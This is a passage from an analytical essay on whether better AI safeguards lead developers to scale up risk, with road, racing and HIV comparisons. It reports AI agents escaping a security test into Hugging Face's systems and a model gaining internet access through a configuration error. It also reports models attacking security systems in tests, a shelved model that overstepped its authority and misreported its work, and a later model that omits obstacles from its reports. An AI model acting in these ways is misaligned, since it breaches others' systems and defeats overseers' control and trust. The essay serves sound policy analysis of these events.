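Amodei rejects an indefinite pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes developers can build powerful AI safely, or why he expects to notice if that stops being true. The post also asks him to say whether an indefinite pause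 would be desirable if it included every relevant party, which would clarify whether he objects to any such pause or only to a unilateral one.

A pause does need a condition for ending it, but the choice of condition matters. The reviewer could let Northfield resume once the next model would carry no more than the old 10% risk, or only once it would carry no more than 5%. Both conditions are clear, but only the second leaves the public with any of the reduction in risk. The need for a way to end the pause therefore supports having some ceiling on risk, but not setting it at the old level.

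People must also be able to tell when the condition has been met. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined in 2023, hoping to fill them in later, and by 2026 it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold it had defined. The new policy is clearer about when a company in the lead can end a delay, but one of the conditions has nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's delay may end because it has contained the risk or because a competitor has caught up, and in the second case the risk may be unchanged. The defence of this condition is that waiting protects nobody if a rival is about to build the same thing.

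A condition on safeguards also does not control how fast a company moves once it has met the condition. Anthropic seems to have accepted this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research as a separate question, which rules against dangerous deployments may not cover.

### Safety work needs a reward

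A rule that lets a company build a better model only once its safeguards are ready gives it a commercial reason to finish them. A company that can't build anything new, however safe it becomes, lacks that reason. Anthropic hoped that if every leading developer adopted such a policy, competition would push them to solve safety problems. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

Whether permission to scale lowers risk depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose Northfield's current model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and the larger model it wants would have a 20% chance. Ordinary safety work, which Northfield does anyway to keep its customers, cuts either risk by a fifth. Harder work cuts either risk by half, but Northfield will do it only to earn permission for the larger model.

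| | With ordinary safety work | With the harder work |
|---|---|---|
| Present model | 8% | 5% |
| Larger model | 16% | 10% |

With no rule, Northfield trains the larger model, does the ordinary work and ends at 16%. With a conditional rule, it does the harder work and ends at 10%. If a regulator froze capability, Northfield would have no reason to do the harder work and would end at 8%. The conditional rule is 6 points better than no rule and 2 points worse than a freeze. Much of the disagreement over these policies comes from people making different comparisons. A company writing its own policy in 2023, with no law in prospect, could reasonably compare it with no rule. A legislator who can impose a freeze should also compare it with a freeze.

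If Northfield would have done the harder work anyway, because it feared a lawsuit or because its managers believed in it, the risk ends at 10% with or without the conditional rule. The reward then adds no safety, and a freeze would have cut the risk to 5%. In the original example, a smaller reward could do better than either rule. If the regulator allowed only a model a fifth more dangerous than the present one, and that was still enough to get the harder work done, the risk would be 6%. Nobody knows in advance how small the reward can be before a company stops doing the harder work.

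Anthropic reports that its policy did have this effect, giving it an incentive to build increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3. These are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The claim is plausible, since strict filters annoy paying customers and a company looking only at revenue would probably have built looser ones. But the convictions of the people in charge may have mattered as much as the prospect of training the next model. Anthropic also notes that other companies have introduced similar filters. Some may have been copying Anthropic, and some may have been responding to the same danger.

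Anthropic's newer approach relies less on permission to scale as a reward. Since February 2026 it has published a safety roadmap with goals that it describes as public but not binding, and it grades its own progress towards them. It expects these goals to push its staff much as the old requirements did. In early April, it reported that it had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than finishing it, though the company replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones. If public goals work as well as the old requirements did, then permission to scale was never necessary as a reward.

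### More benefit at the same risk

If safety work makes it possible to run a model that is twice as useful with no more danger than before, refusing to run it forgoes benefits such as medical research and cheaper services. Defenders of unlocking can fairly say that society regularly accepts this kind of bargain, as it did when safer aircraft led to more flying.

Trammell's model shows who gains. Take his developer with k = 1, and outsiders who value a world without the new system at 10. When outside researchers raise the safety level S from 2 to 4, the expected payoffs are:

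| | Capability, C | Survival | Developer's payoff (k = 1) | Outsiders' payoff (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety work (S = 2) | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| After, if capability stays the same | 1 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 8.6 |
| After, if risk stays the same | 2 | 0.61 | 1.82 | 7.3 |
| After, if the developer chooses freely | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 6.1 |

More capability at the same risk leaves both sides better off than before the safety work, but the outsiders would have gained about three times as much if the developer had kept capability unchanged. If nobody holds the developer to the same risk, it raises capability to C = 3, where its own payoff is a little higher and the outsiders are worse off than before the safety work. Stopping at C = 2 would lower the developer's payoff by 0.07 and raise the outsiders' by 1.1.

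The outsiders' k of 10 is an assumption, and people who value the present world less would rank the outcomes differently. Anyone with k below about 2.5 prefers the doubled capability to the extra safety, while anyone with k above about 6 would rather the safety work had not happened if the developer chooses freely. A person who gets only half of each gain in capability but would lose everything in a catastrophe makes the same choices as someone with a full share and twice the k. The bargain therefore looks worst to people who like their lives as they are and expect little from AI, and they have no vote in a company's decision.

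In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about society as a whole. In his model, an AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society decides how many years to run it before switching it off and living on the gains. The growth and risk figures are illustrative. At the start, people value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption.

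Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as 10% more consumption outweighs a 1% chance of everyone dying. That holds while a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. As people grow richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption, so this ratio rises from six to ten, and society then stops running the AI. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the ratio takes 40 years to reach ten. By then people consume 55 times as much as at the start, and there is a one in three chance that everyone has died. If well-being instead levels off towards a ceiling, society may stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

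The 40-year case is Trammell's model in another form. Capability is the logarithm of consumption, k is 6, and S, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, is 10. Halving the yearly risk to 0.5% doubles S to 20, so society runs the AI for 140 years and its total risk of extinction rises from 33% to 50%. In the case with a ceiling on well-being, the same halving leads society to run the AI for 11 years instead of four and a half, and total risk rises from 4.4% to 5.3%. The offset share is above 100% in both cases, although no company is imposing the risk on anyone. The people who face the danger also enjoy the growth, and by their own values they are better off.

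I think the best case for unlocking further scaling is that a rise in total risk isn't always a mistake. This argument requires everyone to share in the gains and to have agreed to the risk, which Jones assumes by letting one decision-maker stand for the whole society. Jones also finds that people would accept much higher risks if AI lengthened their lives, because they would be risking years of life to gain more years.

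In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from what people pay to avoid ordinary dangers. American estimates put the value of preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. If people would gain that much from lower risk, governments have good reason to fund safety work directly, and they don't have to rely only on rewarding developers with permission to build more dangerous models.

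### Why a careful developer might want to stay in front

A developer that falls behind may lose the chance to study the newest models, and other companies may stop paying attention to how it behaves. Anthropic now relies most on this argument. Amodei says that a responsible company at the frontier can publish safety techniques for others to use and influence its competitors to adopt better practices. For example, he asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

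Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. It is hard to say how much of this Anthropic caused, because METR had proposed the idea and governments were also applying pressure at the May 2024 summit in Seoul, where METR records that sixteen companies agreed to write policies.

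Amodei concedes the main difficulty, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi argues that by racing to build the most powerful systems, Anthropic encourages others to join that race as well as the race to the top. He thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate. He also questions the recruitment story, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice that had little to do with their decision.

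Amodei also says that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for using all the capability that a safeguard permits. According to Mathur, Amodei says the gap between the leading American companies is often only a few months. A developer that gave up a month or two of progress would still have models nearly as strong as anyone's to study, and other companies would still compete with it for staff.

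Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, gives another reason to doubt that safety research needs the very latest model. Anthropic planned to use the strongest models at one safety level to develop the protections for the next, so it would not need to build the more dangerous model first. The plan could fail if the next generation misbehaves in ways its predecessors never did, as researchers who worry about deceptive AI expect. Somebody would then have to study the stronger model, but they could do so under tight security, without releasing it to millions of users.

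## Whether safety concerns hold AI developers back in practice

Better safeguards can release only capability that a developer was holding back, so it matters whether AI developers have been holding any back.

### The objection that developers show no restraint

In a comment on *Notes on risk compensation*, one reader argued that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that people hold back a lot from what they might achieve if they weren't worried about safety. The reader did not think this was happening in 2024 and thought it might never happen. Developers might go at full speed until they either succeed or cause a catastrophe, in which case safety work is good in the ordinary way.

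The reader did allow for a future in which every developer is restrained and earlier progress on safety makes them all less worried, and so less careful. But such a future looks most dangerous when developers disagree about the risk, because the one who sees the least danger presses ahead. Much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risk is, so it might do good even where Trammell's argument is strongest.

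Trammell largely accepted the point about the present, but repeated his guess that this had a good chance of changing as systems became more powerful and dangerous. He was glad to hear that safety work might be doing more to inform people about risk than to make capability easier to pursue, and said his argument was a reason to keep it that way.

In Trammell's model, a developer that has reached the limit of useful capability can look exactly like one held back by fear. With k = 1 and a safety level of 4, both may choose a capability of 3. The difference shows only after further safety work, which makes the first developer safer but leads the second to build more and become more dangerous. Trammell in effect predicts that fear will hold AI developers back more as the technology offers them more to gain.

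### What companies held back in 2025 and 2026

Since Trammell wrote, two leading developers have publicly tied particular training runs or releases to safeguards.

| Episode | What the company held back | What it offered | What it then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No reported delay, but its policy required stronger protections | Filters against weapons misuse, tighter security | Released the model with those protections |
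| OpenAI, training, August 2026 | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Isolated test environments, wider monitoring | Restarted the large run on 28 August |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Parts of development and release, and the most advanced cyber abilities | Better refusals, tests of the model's conduct, live monitoring | Released the model, with advanced cyber work for a small group first |
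| OpenAI, training, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | Repairs, and no internet access | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The whole release | A new version with stricter cyber limits | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

### Anthropic prepares before it has to

Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections before it knew that any model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required them for any model that had crossed a capability threshold, or that it could not yet determine was sufficiently far below one. Claude Opus 4 was in the second group. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the protections, but Anthropic started building them because it expected stronger models soon, according to the full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

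The new filters blocked a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, attacks that reliably get past a model's protections and extract long chains of dangerous instructions, rather than at single facts that anyone can look up. It also put more than 100 security controls around the weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which would slow the theft of such large files. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard, and said it might loosen the protections on Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

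On one reading, the system worked as intended. Anthropic met a higher standard than it was sure it needed, with a moderate increase in computing power, and customers got a stronger model with stronger protection. On the other reading, Anthropic used the safety gained from the filters to release a more capable model that the policy would otherwise have kept off the market.

The second reading depends on Anthropic being willing to hold back an unprotected Opus 4. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* relays a report in TIME that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. That finding is stronger than Anthropic's own statement, and it would have made an unprotected release hard to reconcile with the policy. But a company can also avoid a delay by deciding that its model isn't dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who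 helped design the policy, later said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. If it had, an Opus 4 without filters might have been released at about the same time, and the filters would have reduced risk without making an earlier release possible.

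Anthropic's releases in 2026 separate the model from its safeguards more clearly. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview a limited release in April, then released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Each pair is one model with different safeguards, so the safeguards can affect only who uses the model and for what. That still counts as capability here, since the term includes breadth of use. The wider access used up a safety gain only if Anthropic would not have opened the model to the same people without the extra protection.

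### OpenAI stops some training and starts again

OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of restraint, because the company stopped work it had already planned. In July 2026 its AI agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI found early signs that Astra, a model it was about to finish, might be dangerously good at hacking. On 7 August it concluded that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, the highest in its own framework. It promised to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place. This may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

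OpenAI gave its fullest account on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs would stay paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI now required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and estimated that this took extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

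Ten days later OpenAI restarted the large run, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, before Astra's release, explained that the run was for future versions of Astra. In the same post OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

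OpenAI's evidence for releasing GPT-6 Astra was mostly comparative. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a trap based on the July break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when its task was too hard. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Less than a week after the release on 3 September, OpenAI added a change note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that clarified how the test related to Astra's training. OpenAI also warned in the note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

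OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work, and planned to give wider access to people defending systems through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It expected the safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work.

A defender of unlocking would point out that OpenAI found a problem, spent weeks and much computing power fixing it, and resumed under stronger controls. The earlier monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools. Without the July incident, the large run would probably have gone ahead with that monitoring, so the new controls made the run safer.

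A sceptic can point to the same dates. OpenAI stopped because it was worried, and once its engineers had given it grounds to worry less, it started again by training a more capable successor. If no adequate safeguards had been available and OpenAI had kept its word, that training run would still have been on hold.

The pause is evidence for Trammell's mechanism, even if the restart was the right decision. In his model, a developer that learns its systems are less safe than it believed should reduce capability, and OpenAI did this in August. A company that slows down after bad news about safety may well speed up after good news. The two responses need not be equally strong, since a publicized break-in puts far more pressure on managers than an unpublicized improvement to a filter.

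The pressure to hold back can come from concerns other than fear of catastrophe. OpenAI may have worried about lawsuits, regulators or its planned stock market listing. The source of the pressure makes little difference to risk compensation, as long as better safeguards relieve it.

### A shelved model and its replacement

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, which the company disclosed on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems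 in an earlier review. OpenAI said it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a day before a conference where developers had expected major announcements. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to users, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. This is the strongest piece of evidence against the claim that developers show no restraint, because OpenAI held back a finished product at a commercially awkward moment. However, part of the complaint was about quality. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held such a model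 back.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months later according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report on the model contains evidence for both sides. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model ran its own code on a target in 53.5% of attempts in a test built on recent browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. The price for developers fell by 20%, which should increase use.

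OpenAI tightened the default limits on cyber requests at the same time, so much that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors what its models do internally and can stop them. So, at least in cybersecurity, ordinary customers had access to less ability even though the underlying ability had increased.

GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in some respects. It more often leaves obstacles out of reports on its work, and in early tests it was less resistant to attempts to get round its rules. The omission of obstacles is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1, since the published comparison is with the older GPT-6. A comparison with GPT-6.1 would help show whether the pause earned the release.

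### How much restraint this amounts to

The commenter's claim that nobody was holding back is no longer true of OpenAI, which has stopped training runs and shelved a model. Trammell's guess about the direction of change looks right so far. The Axios article *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the Hugging Face incident had begun a wider shift in how the labs think about scaling safely, but one anonymous remark is weak evidence about a whole industry.

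Most of these delays were short, so they don't show developers holding back a lot. The training pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that the August pause did not cover all research, training or products. If safety concerns stop Northfield from training for one month a year, perfect safeguards could restore only that month. The possible offset from this source is therefore small.

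Restricted access leaves more room for risk to increase. Astra already had its most advanced cyber abilities when only a few testers could use them, so OpenAI could widen access quickly, without new training, if it came to trust its filters. Wider access is therefore the first place to look for signs that safety gains are leading to more risk. As of November, however, OpenAI had tightened the default limits as the model grew stronger.

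The cost of safeguards also matters. If monitoring adds 20% to computing costs, a company that runs 100 units of monitored computing pays for 120. If a better monitor added only 5%, the same budget would cover about 14% more work. Capability would rise without anyone becoming more willing to take risks.

Companies also differ in how readily they pause. In the same week that OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic held that its most capable models would not require one if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's safeguards may have been better, or the company may have been easier to reassure. In either case, it was treating safeguards as a substitute for slowing down.

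### When the rule gives way instead

Gallagher, whose organisation, the Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, argues that companies tend to set aside their commitments when they conflict with a launch. xAI, for example, published a rule in August 2025 against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said that the rule did not apply to coding models.

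In February 2026, Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think reasoning mode and at first cited safety tests of an older model. It later told the Midas Project that it had run more tests. That same month, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first "High" cyber model, then argued that its framework was ambiguous about whether certain safeguards were required.

Gallagher writes as a critic, and the companies dispute some of these readings. If the account is broadly right, it is bad news for safety in general but weakens the case for risk compensation. If a developer would have released the model whatever its safeguards, better filters don't cause the release, so every improvement in them is a net gain. No one can consistently argue that a company ignored its safety rules in a release and also that better safeguards allowed it to scale in that same release.

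xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on MASK, just inside the 50% limit. A developer that used its whole allowance would score about that, but the score could also be due to chance, and one result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What would settle the counterfactual

The two readings of each episode cover the same events but differ on what the company would have done without the safeguard. Suppose Northfield's current model has a 4% risk, which new safeguards would cut to 2%. A larger model would have a 10% risk without the safeguards and a 5% risk with them. Northfield installs the safeguards and releases the larger model, and everyone sees the risk rise from 4% to 5%.

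| Without the safeguards, Northfield would have | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released the larger model anyway | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Released a medium model (6% without safeguards, 3% with) | 6% | 5% | 67% |
| Kept the present model | 4% | 5% | 150% |

The public record is consistent with all three rows. Companies announce what they did but rarely what they had planned, so outsiders tend to guess the plans according to how much they trust the company.

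Internal plans would be the most useful evidence of whether developers use safety gains to increase capability. OpenAI presumably had a size in mind for its largest run before the July incident. If the run it restarted on 28 August was that size, the new safeguards only let it resume its earlier plan. If OpenAI enlarged the run once the monitoring was in place, some of the safety gain went into capability. The same comparison could be made for Astra's release date and the list of customers who were to get its cyber tools.

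The closest thing to an experiment is OpenAI's staggered restart of its research jobs. The company checked the jobs one by one, and some resumed under the new controls while others waited for further changes. If each job restarted soon after it met the new standard, the safeguards, not just the passage of a few weeks, determined the timing. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI moved its safety research to the new environments first. It also doesn't show whether a company would wait for a safeguard that engineers can't build, which is the hardest test.

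A company could produce better evidence by writing down, before it starts work on a safeguard, what it will train or release if the safeguard succeeds and what it will do if the safeguard fails. A reviewer could then compare the outcome with the plan.

### Why the effect takes time to show

Even with good records, a study can miss the offset if it measures risk too early. Suppose Northfield's risk is 0.4% a month and new safeguards halve it in January. In October the company releases a larger model that it would not have released without the safeguards, which raises the risk to 0.5% a month. Someone who measures in June finds that risk has halved and that nothing has been offset. Over two years, the monthly risks add up to 9.3%, compared with 9.6% with no safeguards and 4.8% with the safeguards but no larger model, so the offset share is about 94%.

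Trammell warns researchers that they may be misled if they see no speed-up from last month's safety paper, since drivers also take time to realise that their cars have become safer. AI developers monitor their safeguards more closely than drivers monitor their brakes, so they may respond sooner, but a large training run still takes time to plan and carry out. Safeguards also build on one another, which makes it hard to attribute a particular release to a particular improvement. OpenAI, for example, says that it has strengthened its cyber protections with each launch since February 2026.

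The order of events can also hide risk compensation. Anthropic started on its ASL-3 protections because it expected stronger models, so the plan for more capability came before the safeguard. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which would let its safeguards grow along with capability. A company that believes this may commit to a larger training run because of protections it has not built yet. Its capability would then rise before its safety improved, and a comparison that started when the safeguard took effect would miss the increase.

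## How large risk compensation was in cars, racing and medicine

Researchers have only a handful of AI releases and pauses to study, and no catastrophes, but accidents on roads and racetracks are frequent enough to check whether people offset gains in safety by taking more risks. The findings there range from almost no compensation to complete compensation.

### Peltzman and the American safety standards

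In 1966 the US government began to require seat belts and other safety devices in all new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman thought these studies ignored how drivers would respond. According to the summary of his theory in Robertson (1977), *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, drivers want to save time, partly to earn more, and they weigh this against the expected harm from a crash. They therefore drive faster when a device makes crashes less harmful. If this is right, more pedestrians should die, because seat belts don't protect them.

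Peltzman's 1975 study compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the car safety rules. He concluded that riskier driving had offset virtually all of the rules' benefit. The safety devices had saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians had died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

This conclusion depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the rules, and critics immediately challenged it. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations for deaths over time and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Robertson adjusted the model for how often cars and motorcycles were involved in deaths, removed measures that he thought distorted the result, and found that regulation had saved lives. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model on richer data and found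 little or no compensation. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it.

Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask a student who handed it in to redo it. He maintains that his critics accept the basic theory and now disagree only about the size of the response in each case (Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*).

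### Seat-belt laws

The pedestrian test works better when safety improves at different times in different places. American states adopted seat-belt laws one by one from December 1984. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* used data on belt use and deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

Cohen and Einav found that when seat belt laws raised belt use, fewer people died inside cars and there was no significant change in deaths outside them. They looked at changes within each state and used only the part of the rise in belt use that the laws had caused. A simple comparison between states had seemed to support Peltzman, because states where more people wore belts had more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. But people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so this pattern would appear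 even if belts had no effect on driving.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal road safety agency had expected 5,536. They attribute the gap to the agency's method of measuring belt use, not to riskier driving, so it would be wrong to read the gap as an offset share of between 46% and 73%, which is what the offset formula gives. The formula is reliable only if the safety gain at unchanged behaviour is estimated accurately.

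They also report one result that they can't explain. In one version of the analysis, laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with about 6% fewer deaths inside cars and 9% more outside. If the 9% came entirely from riskier driving, and that driving endangered people inside cars equally, belts alone must have cut deaths inside cars by about 13.5% to produce the 6% fall. With roughly 35,000 deaths a year inside cars and 5,000 outside, belts would have saved about 4,700 lives a year if nobody had driven differently, but the net saving was about 1,600, an offset share of about 65%. The extra deaths disappear in another version of the same analysis, so this is closer to a worst case than to a best estimate.

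Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the work with data up to 2019. The stricter laws still cut deaths inside cars, by 5% to 9%, and most of their estimates again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. The exceptions came mainly when they gave populous states more weight. In three of four of those estimates, states that had tightened a weak law had significantly more deaths outside cars, so some compensation is possible.

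Newfoundland's seat-belt law raised belt use from 16% to 77%, while belt use barely changed in neighbouring Nova Scotia, which had no law. Canadian researchers recorded speed, following distance, left turns across traffic and stopping at amber lights in both provinces. Driving changed in much the same way in each, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways after the law.

### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

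Anti-lock brakes (ABS) stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can steer while braking hard. Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* cites a forecast that fitting ABS to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a Munich study that randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS and recorded their accidents from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment matters because cautious people may be more likely to buy safer cars. The two groups crashed equally often, which suggests that changes in driving cancelled the brakes' safety benefit. The researchers identified six ways this happened, including drivers paying less attention because they felt safer. But according to Evans, the crashes that ABS apparently caused were less severe than those it prevented, so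 total harm probably fell. The offset share is therefore about 100% for the number of crashes and probably lower for total harm.

Other studies disagree about how drivers respond to ABS. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that on a test track, drivers who had practised with ABS chose to go slightly faster, and their emergency stopping distance was no shorter than with ordinary brakes. A study of 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport found that those with ABS followed the car in front more closely. But when NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lent people instrumented cars for a month with ABS and a month without, it found no significant difference in how they drove. NHTSA also measured the speeds of cars on Ohio roads and again found no difference. The British transport laboratory TRL found that men up to the age of 55 had about 16% fewer accidents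 in cars with ABS, with a plausible range of 1% to 28%.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) criticised most earlier tests for using national or state totals, which can't show what individual drivers do. Using data on individual drivers, they found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on safety, and they took this as support for risk compensation.

ABS can cause some harm even if drivers stay as careful as ever, because a car that stops faster gives the driver behind less time to react. Evans compared seven American models made with and without ABS. On wet roads, the cars with it were about 32% less likely to run into the car in front and 30% more likely to be hit from behind.

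### Racing drivers

Studies of motor racing avoid many of the problems of road studies. In NASCAR, a stock car series, the cars are similar, safety equipment is compulsory, and researchers can follow "the same drivers, on the same tracks", as the economist Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007).

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that NASCAR drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Their data run from 1972 to 1993 (Building Speed, *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*, 2015). The racing news site Jayski reports in *Study* (2007) that accidents rose but total injuries still fell, so riskier driving offset only part of the safety gain. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a single major safety rule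 and found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews, who don't wear the drivers' equipment.

Neither abstract says how big the effect was. The best available figure comes from Andrew Maness's study of 662 races between 1994 and 2013. According to Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), an economics blog, Maness found that a 10% improvement in driver safety raised competitors' recklessness by up to 3.8%. At that upper figure, if recklessness translates directly into wrecks and each wreck does 10% less harm, total harm falls by 6.6% instead of 10%, an offset of about 34%. *Notes on risk compensation* cites NASCAR for especially strong evidence of a large effect, but the evidence may be strong even if the effect is only moderate. Races are easier to measure than roads, so studying them can reveal a moderate response that road studies would miss.

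Compensation was closer to complete in the early decades of Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that the safety changes made from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

### HIV prevention

In one case from medicine, people barely seem to respond. Circumcision reduces a man's chance of catching HIV, and health workers have worried that circumcised men might feel protected and take more risks. Researchers who pooled 15 studies of men who have sex with men found that circumcised men were no more likely to skip condoms or have several partners, regardless of age or where they lived. The offset share on those two measures is about zero.

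The evidence is limited because studies of sexual behaviour usually rely on self-reports and many men were circumcised as babies. A man who never chose the protection, or doesn't know that it protects him, has no reason to change his behaviour. Beliefs about condoms do seem to affect behaviour. A 2015 study found that adolescents who think condoms make sex completely safe start having sex earlier, although those who plan to start early may have more reason to believe it. Edward Green, a researcher at Harvard, has argued that compensation could explain why handing out condoms has failed to reverse the spread of HIV. Neither claim is enough to calculate an offset share.

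### The results side by side

| Case | What happened after safety improved | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| US car standards, Peltzman's estimate | Fewer deaths inside cars, more outside | About 100%, but later studies found much less |
| US seat-belt laws, Cohen and Einav | Fewer deaths inside cars, no clear change outside | About 0%, or 65% on the worst estimate |
| Munich taxis with ABS | As many crashes, but less severe | About 100% of crashes, less of harm |
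| NASCAR, Sobel and Nesbit | More accidents, fewer injuries | Between 0% and 100% |
| NASCAR, Maness | Up to 3.8% more recklessness for 10% more safety | Up to about 34% |
| Formula One, 1963–1973 | Casualties unchanged | About 100% |
| Circumcision and HIV | No more risk-taking | About 0% |

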